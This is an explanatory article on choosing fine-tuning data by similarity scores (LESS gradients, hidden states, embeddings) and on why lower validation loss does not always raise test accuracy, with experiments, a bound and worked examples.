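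With LESS gradients, validation loss rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest, and the correlation was high on all five tasks. The closest band always gave the lowest loss. With hidden states and sentence embeddings, the correlations were very low. On BBH, the band farthest from the validation set by hidden-state distance gave the lowest loss of all ten, and the same happened on MMLU-Pro with sentence embeddings.

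This result partly fills a gap in the fidelity evidence, because the leave-one-out experiments did not cover LESS's cosine scores. Despite normalization, random projection and borrowed checkpoints, the scores ranked groups of examples correctly by their effect on the loss. But the test was fairly easy. Averaging over 500 examples hides errors in individual scores, and the runs were very short. With a batch size of 128, two epochs on 500 examples take only eight steps, so errors in the first-order estimate have little time to build up. The loss was also measured on the same validation examples used for selection, so the correlation doesn't show that loss on new questions would follow the same order.

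Test scores followed the gradient ranking less closely than validation loss did. With gradients, the correlation was strong on four of the five tasks. It was weaker and less consistent with the other two kinds of vector. But in the closest band, the one a team would train on, sentence embeddings gave better test scores than gradients on four of the five tasks, despite much higher validation loss.

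These two findings are compatible because we can infer little about the top band from a correlation over all the bands. Suppose two methods give the following accuracies over five bands.

| Method | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 40 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 36 | −1 |
| Y | 42 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 0 |

Y is the better choice for a team that trains only on the first band, even though X ranks the whole pool perfectly and Y's ranking is useless overall.

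In the summary for general readers published with their paper, Nayak and colleagues describe gradients as the only vectors for which closeness to the target is consistently associated with better fine-tuning results. The experiments support this claim for validation loss, but it is too strong for test scores. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the gradient signal does not consistently lead to better performance.

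Closeness in meaning also doesn't reliably predict task performance. *Support or Magnitude?* (2026) compared five selection methods, each with three scoring models, and measured how much closer the selected data was to the benchmark questions than random data. Across the 15 combinations, closeness had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the gain in performance on a version of GSM8K, and only weak correlations on the other benchmarks. Even the GSM8K result is uncertain, because with 15 points chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 4% of the time, and the study didn't correct for testing several benchmarks.

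A team with a 5% budget selects only the upper half of the first band, so it also needs to know whether the order matters within that band. Nayak and colleagues split the first band into ten smaller ones of about 2,000 examples and repeated the test. Gradient scores still ranked these bands well by validation loss, while scores from the other vectors often ranked them backward. But test scores hardly differed between the small bands, so on these tasks a more precise ranking within the top tenth of the pool would gain a team little.

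### Larger budgets

In the next experiment, the researchers used only round-robin selection and varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples (0.25% to 5% of the pool). They trained three models for each setting.

LESS gradients gave the lowest validation loss on every task. At larger budgets, hidden states and sentence embeddings sometimes gave a higher loss than random selection. For some combinations, the loss stopped falling or rose as the budget increased. That would not happen if every added example lowered the loss and the effects were additive.

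Gradient-based selection did best on test questions from BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, by a clear margin. Selection by hidden states did best on GSM8K at every budget, although gradient-based selection had the lower loss there. On code, random selection was about as good as selection by hidden states at the larger budgets. Random selection often did worse than the targeted methods at small budgets, but it caught up as the budget grew.

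The comparison gives every method the same number of examples, but LESS chose shorter ones than the other two methods on all five tasks, so its models trained on fewer tokens. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples help explain why hidden states and embeddings perform competitively at larger budgets. Giving every method the same number of tokens would show how much of those two methods' success comes from length.

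### Comparing the selection rules

The researchers also compared the selection rules using LESS gradients as the vectors throughout. Unbalanced optimal transport gave the lowest validation loss on three of the five tasks and was competitive on the other two. But round-robin tended to give the best test scores at small budgets. At larger budgets, unbalanced optimal transport and the nearest-neighbor rule that corrects for duplicates did modestly better.

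The doubly greedy rule, which ranks candidates by their best match with any single validation example, gave the highest loss on three tasks and also did badly on test questions. This is probably because one validation example with unusually high scores can determine most of the selection. When selecting 500 training examples for GSM8K, round-robin picks 62 or 63 for each of the eight validation questions, while the doubly greedy rule has no minimum per question.

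The original LESS experiments used a rule similar to round-robin, but averaged the validation gradients within each subtask first. The two rules are the same on TyDiQA, where each language has one validation example, but not on BBH, where each task has three. The results are a good reason to try round-robin with LESS scores, but they don't measure how much it would have improved performance in the original experiments.

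TSDS used straight-line distances, so this comparison's use of cosines could have put its nearest-neighbor rules at a disadvantage. When the researchers reran those rules with straight-line distances, performance followed much the same pattern across budgets.

They also selected one training set for all five tasks with Llama-3.2-3B, by pooling all 184 validation examples in one list. Round-robin selection then divides the budget in proportion to each task's number of validation examples, so BBH gets 44% of the picks and GSM8K 4%, regardless of which task has more room to improve. The results were still close to those from selecting a separate training set for each task.

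### Newer models and a different pool

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. Gradient similarity predicted validation loss for all four. Test scores on BBH and code followed the bands less closely for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which were pretrained on a very large amount of text for their size.

LESS with round-robin still did better than hidden states and embeddings on most tasks for these models. The best selection rule seems to depend partly on the task. Round-robin did best on BBH with both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, while unbalanced optimal transport often did best on MMLU-Pro with OLMo3-7B at higher budgets.

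Qwen3-4B, however, did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the pool may have too few examples that could improve the model further, or that some of the test may have leaked into the model's pretraining data. In either case, comparing selection methods would show only which one reduces performance least. A team can check for this problem by testing the untuned model first, which takes no training.

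The Dolci pool comes from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection that builds on Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 with more mathematics, code, safety data and precise instructions. The researchers removed examples that require outside tools and sampled 200,000 of the rest. They also raised the length limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens because these examples are longer.

Gradients again predicted validation loss well for nearly every model and task. But hidden states and sentence embeddings now matched or beat them on test questions for BBH, code and GSM8K. LESS kept a consistent lead only on TyDiQA, and no selection rule was best overall. The paper's main text and appendix differ somewhat on how closely test scores followed the bands on this pool. The relationship was less consistent according to the main text, but often strong, and strongest for LESS, according to the appendix.

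Changing the pool therefore changed how much a lower loss helped on the test, but did not make gradient scores worse at predicting the loss. Judging by the Tülu 2 results alone, a team would have favored gradients for BBH, but with Dolci it might have done as well with embeddings, which take far less computation.

The gap between loss and performance may also explain why scoring examples with a model's own gradients is not always the best way to choose its training data. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on data that other models had scored. At the higher budgets, data selected by smaller models gave better results than data selected by Llama-2-7B itself on three of the five tasks. Selection with SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M, which have about a fiftieth of Llama-2-7B's parameters, matched or beat random selection on every task. Selection with Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as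 the SmolLM models, often did no better than random.

The amount of pretraining doesn't clearly predict how well a model works as a scoring model. SmolLM2-135M trained on 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM-135M on 600 billion. SmolLM2 did better on BBH and GSM8K at low budgets, while SmolLM matched or beat it on the other tasks.

### A theorem about shrinking gains

Nayak and colleagues offer a theoretical account of why selection helps less as the budget grows. They compare a random set of $B$ examples with the set of the same size that is closest to the validation set. Distance here is the Wasserstein distance $W$, the effort that optimal transport minimizes. With high probability, the random set's test loss exceeds the closest set's by at most

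$$C\,\bigl[\,W(\text{pool}, \text{validation}) + W(\text{closest set}, \text{validation}) + U_B\,\bigr], \qquad U_B = \Delta\left(\frac{C_d}{B^{1/d}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two candidates, $\delta$ controls the probability of an exception, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants. $U_B$ bounds how far a random sample can be from the whole pool. It shrinks as the sample grows, which lowers the maximum benefit of selection.

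For gradient vectors, $U_B$ shrinks very little as the budget grows. With $d = 8{,}192$, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 multiplies the first part of $U_B$ by 0.9996, or by 0.86 if the gradients vary in only 20 directions. The second part falls by a factor of 4.5, but it starts out much smaller than the first unless $C_d$ is tiny.

The two distances in the bound don't vanish either. When the budget reaches the size of the pool, the closest set is the whole pool and a random sample of that size closely resembles it, so selection gives almost no advantage. The bound still allows a gap of at least $2C \cdot W(\text{pool}, \text{validation})$. It is correct under its assumptions, but too loose to explain how quickly random selection caught up in the experiments. A simpler explanation is that the pool runs out of very good examples, so a larger selection has to include weaker ones.

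The theorem also needs assumptions that language models don't satisfy:

- **The training loss is strongly convex, and training reaches its minimum.** A neural network's loss has no single lowest point, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so every minimum has copies elsewhere. Two epochs on 10,000 examples take about 158 steps, which probably ends well short of any minimum.
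- **Examples with nearby vectors have similar gradients.** Cosine similarity breaks this even when the vectors are themselves gradients. The gradients (1, 1) and (10, 10) are at zero distance after normalization, but a step on the second moves the parameters ten times as far.
- **The slope of the loss has an upper limit.** This conflicts with the first assumption unless the parameters stay within a bounded region. The loss ½θ², for instance, is strongly convex, but its slope is θ, which grows forever.

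The second assumption may explain why gradients predicted the loss so much better than the other vectors. Examples with nearby gradient vectors at least push the parameters in similar directions at the checkpoints used to compute those gradients, whereas two texts with similar embeddings may have quite different effects on the model.

### Why a lower loss may not raise accuracy

The validation loss measures how much probability a model gives to the tokens of a fixed answer, while a test checks the answer the model generates. Suppose a model answers each of two questions with its most probable token. Initially, it gives the correct token a probability of 0.60 on the first question and answers correctly. On the second, it gives the correct token 0.45 and a wrong token 0.50, so it answers incorrectly.

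| Training data | Correct token, question 1 | Correct token, question 2 | Average loss | Questions right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Set A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Set B | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2 |

Set A lowers the loss more than five times as much as Set B, but only by making the model more confident in an answer it already had right. Set B lowers the probability of the wrong token on the second question to 0.46, which is just enough to change the model's answer. An accurate influence score would rank Set A above Set B.

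Loss can also be a poor guide to task performance when answers are long, because most of their tokens may have little to do with being correct. In a worked solution of 100 tokens, the final number might be one token. Raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by 0.022. If the model learns the solution's style and the loss on each of the other 99 tokens falls by 0.1, the average falls by 0.099. Data that teaches the style can therefore lower the loss more than data that corrects the final number, even if the model's arithmetic stays the same. For BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA, the test prompt already contains worked examples in the expected style, so learning it from training data may add little.

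Validation loss is always computed with the correct earlier tokens, but a model writing its own answer has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Xia and colleagues say that loss may not track performance in instruction tuning because the generated answers are long. They note that loss tracks performance well in models that have only been pretrained, but that the relationship is much less clear after fine-tuning.

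How a test is scored can widen the gap further. For code, Nayak and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. A model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt would solve 89% of problems this way. A model that always succeeds on half the problems and always fails on the rest would solve only 50%, even though more of its programs work. Data that makes a model more confident could therefore raise the share of programs that work and still lower the score. This might contribute to LESS's weak results on code, but none of these studies tested it.

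The validation set may also be too small. Even if loss and accuracy moved together on each question, lowering the loss on eight questions might not help with 1,319 others. As a baseline, Xia and colleagues trained directly on the validation examples, which is about the fastest way to lower their loss. Test scores changed as follows:

| Model | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.6 → 47.3 | 46.4 → 52.8 | 38.3 → 36.5 |
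| Llama-2-13B | 55.3 → 54.8 | 53.1 → 50.8 | 46.2 → 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4 → 58.8 | 49.6 → 45.4 | 54.9 → 55.5 |

Scores fell in six of the nine cases. Some of the changes are within the variation between runs, which was especially large on TyDiQA, but the drop of 3.6 points for Mistral-7B on MMLU is nine times its standard deviation. Selecting from a large pool is less likely to have this problem, because the model never trains on the validation answers and so can't memorize them.

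A second bound in the paper by Nayak and colleagues, on the test loss after training, gives a rough idea of how much the size of the validation set matters. It contains a term for sampling error proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $M$ is the number of validation examples and $N$ the number of test questions. For GSM8K with a budget of 10,000, the three parts are 0.01, 0.71 and 0.03. About 95% of the term comes from having only eight validation questions, and no choice of training data can reduce that part. With 100 validation questions, the middle part would fall to 0.2. The bound is too loose for its exact values to mean much, but collecting more validation examples may well help more than refining the scores.

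**Other validation objectives.** The first-order derivation doesn't require the validation loss to be cross-entropy, the average negative log probability used so far. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing it with any differentiable measure, such as an estimate of how harmful the model's answers are, but leave this to future work. Yu and colleagues tested an alternative loss that made gradients much better at finding the documents behind a fact, which is a different goal from raising accuracy on a task.

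Accuracy itself has no useful gradient, because a small parameter change usually leaves every answer the same. The expected accuracy of sampled answers does have one. If $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer $y$ and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, then

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) \right]$$

A program can estimate the right side by sampling answers to the validation questions, summing the gradients of the log probabilities of the correct ones, and dividing by the number of answers sampled. An influence score would then compare each candidate with this gradient, which points toward higher expected accuracy instead of toward the wording of a reference answer. The estimate is noisy when correct answers are rare. With ten attempts at each of eight questions, a model that gets a fifth of its samples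 right would produce about 16 correct answers. If the model got none right, the estimated gradient would be zero and could not be used to rank the pool. In 2025, Wang, Lin and others proposed NICE, a method for selecting instruction data when the test measure is not differentiable.
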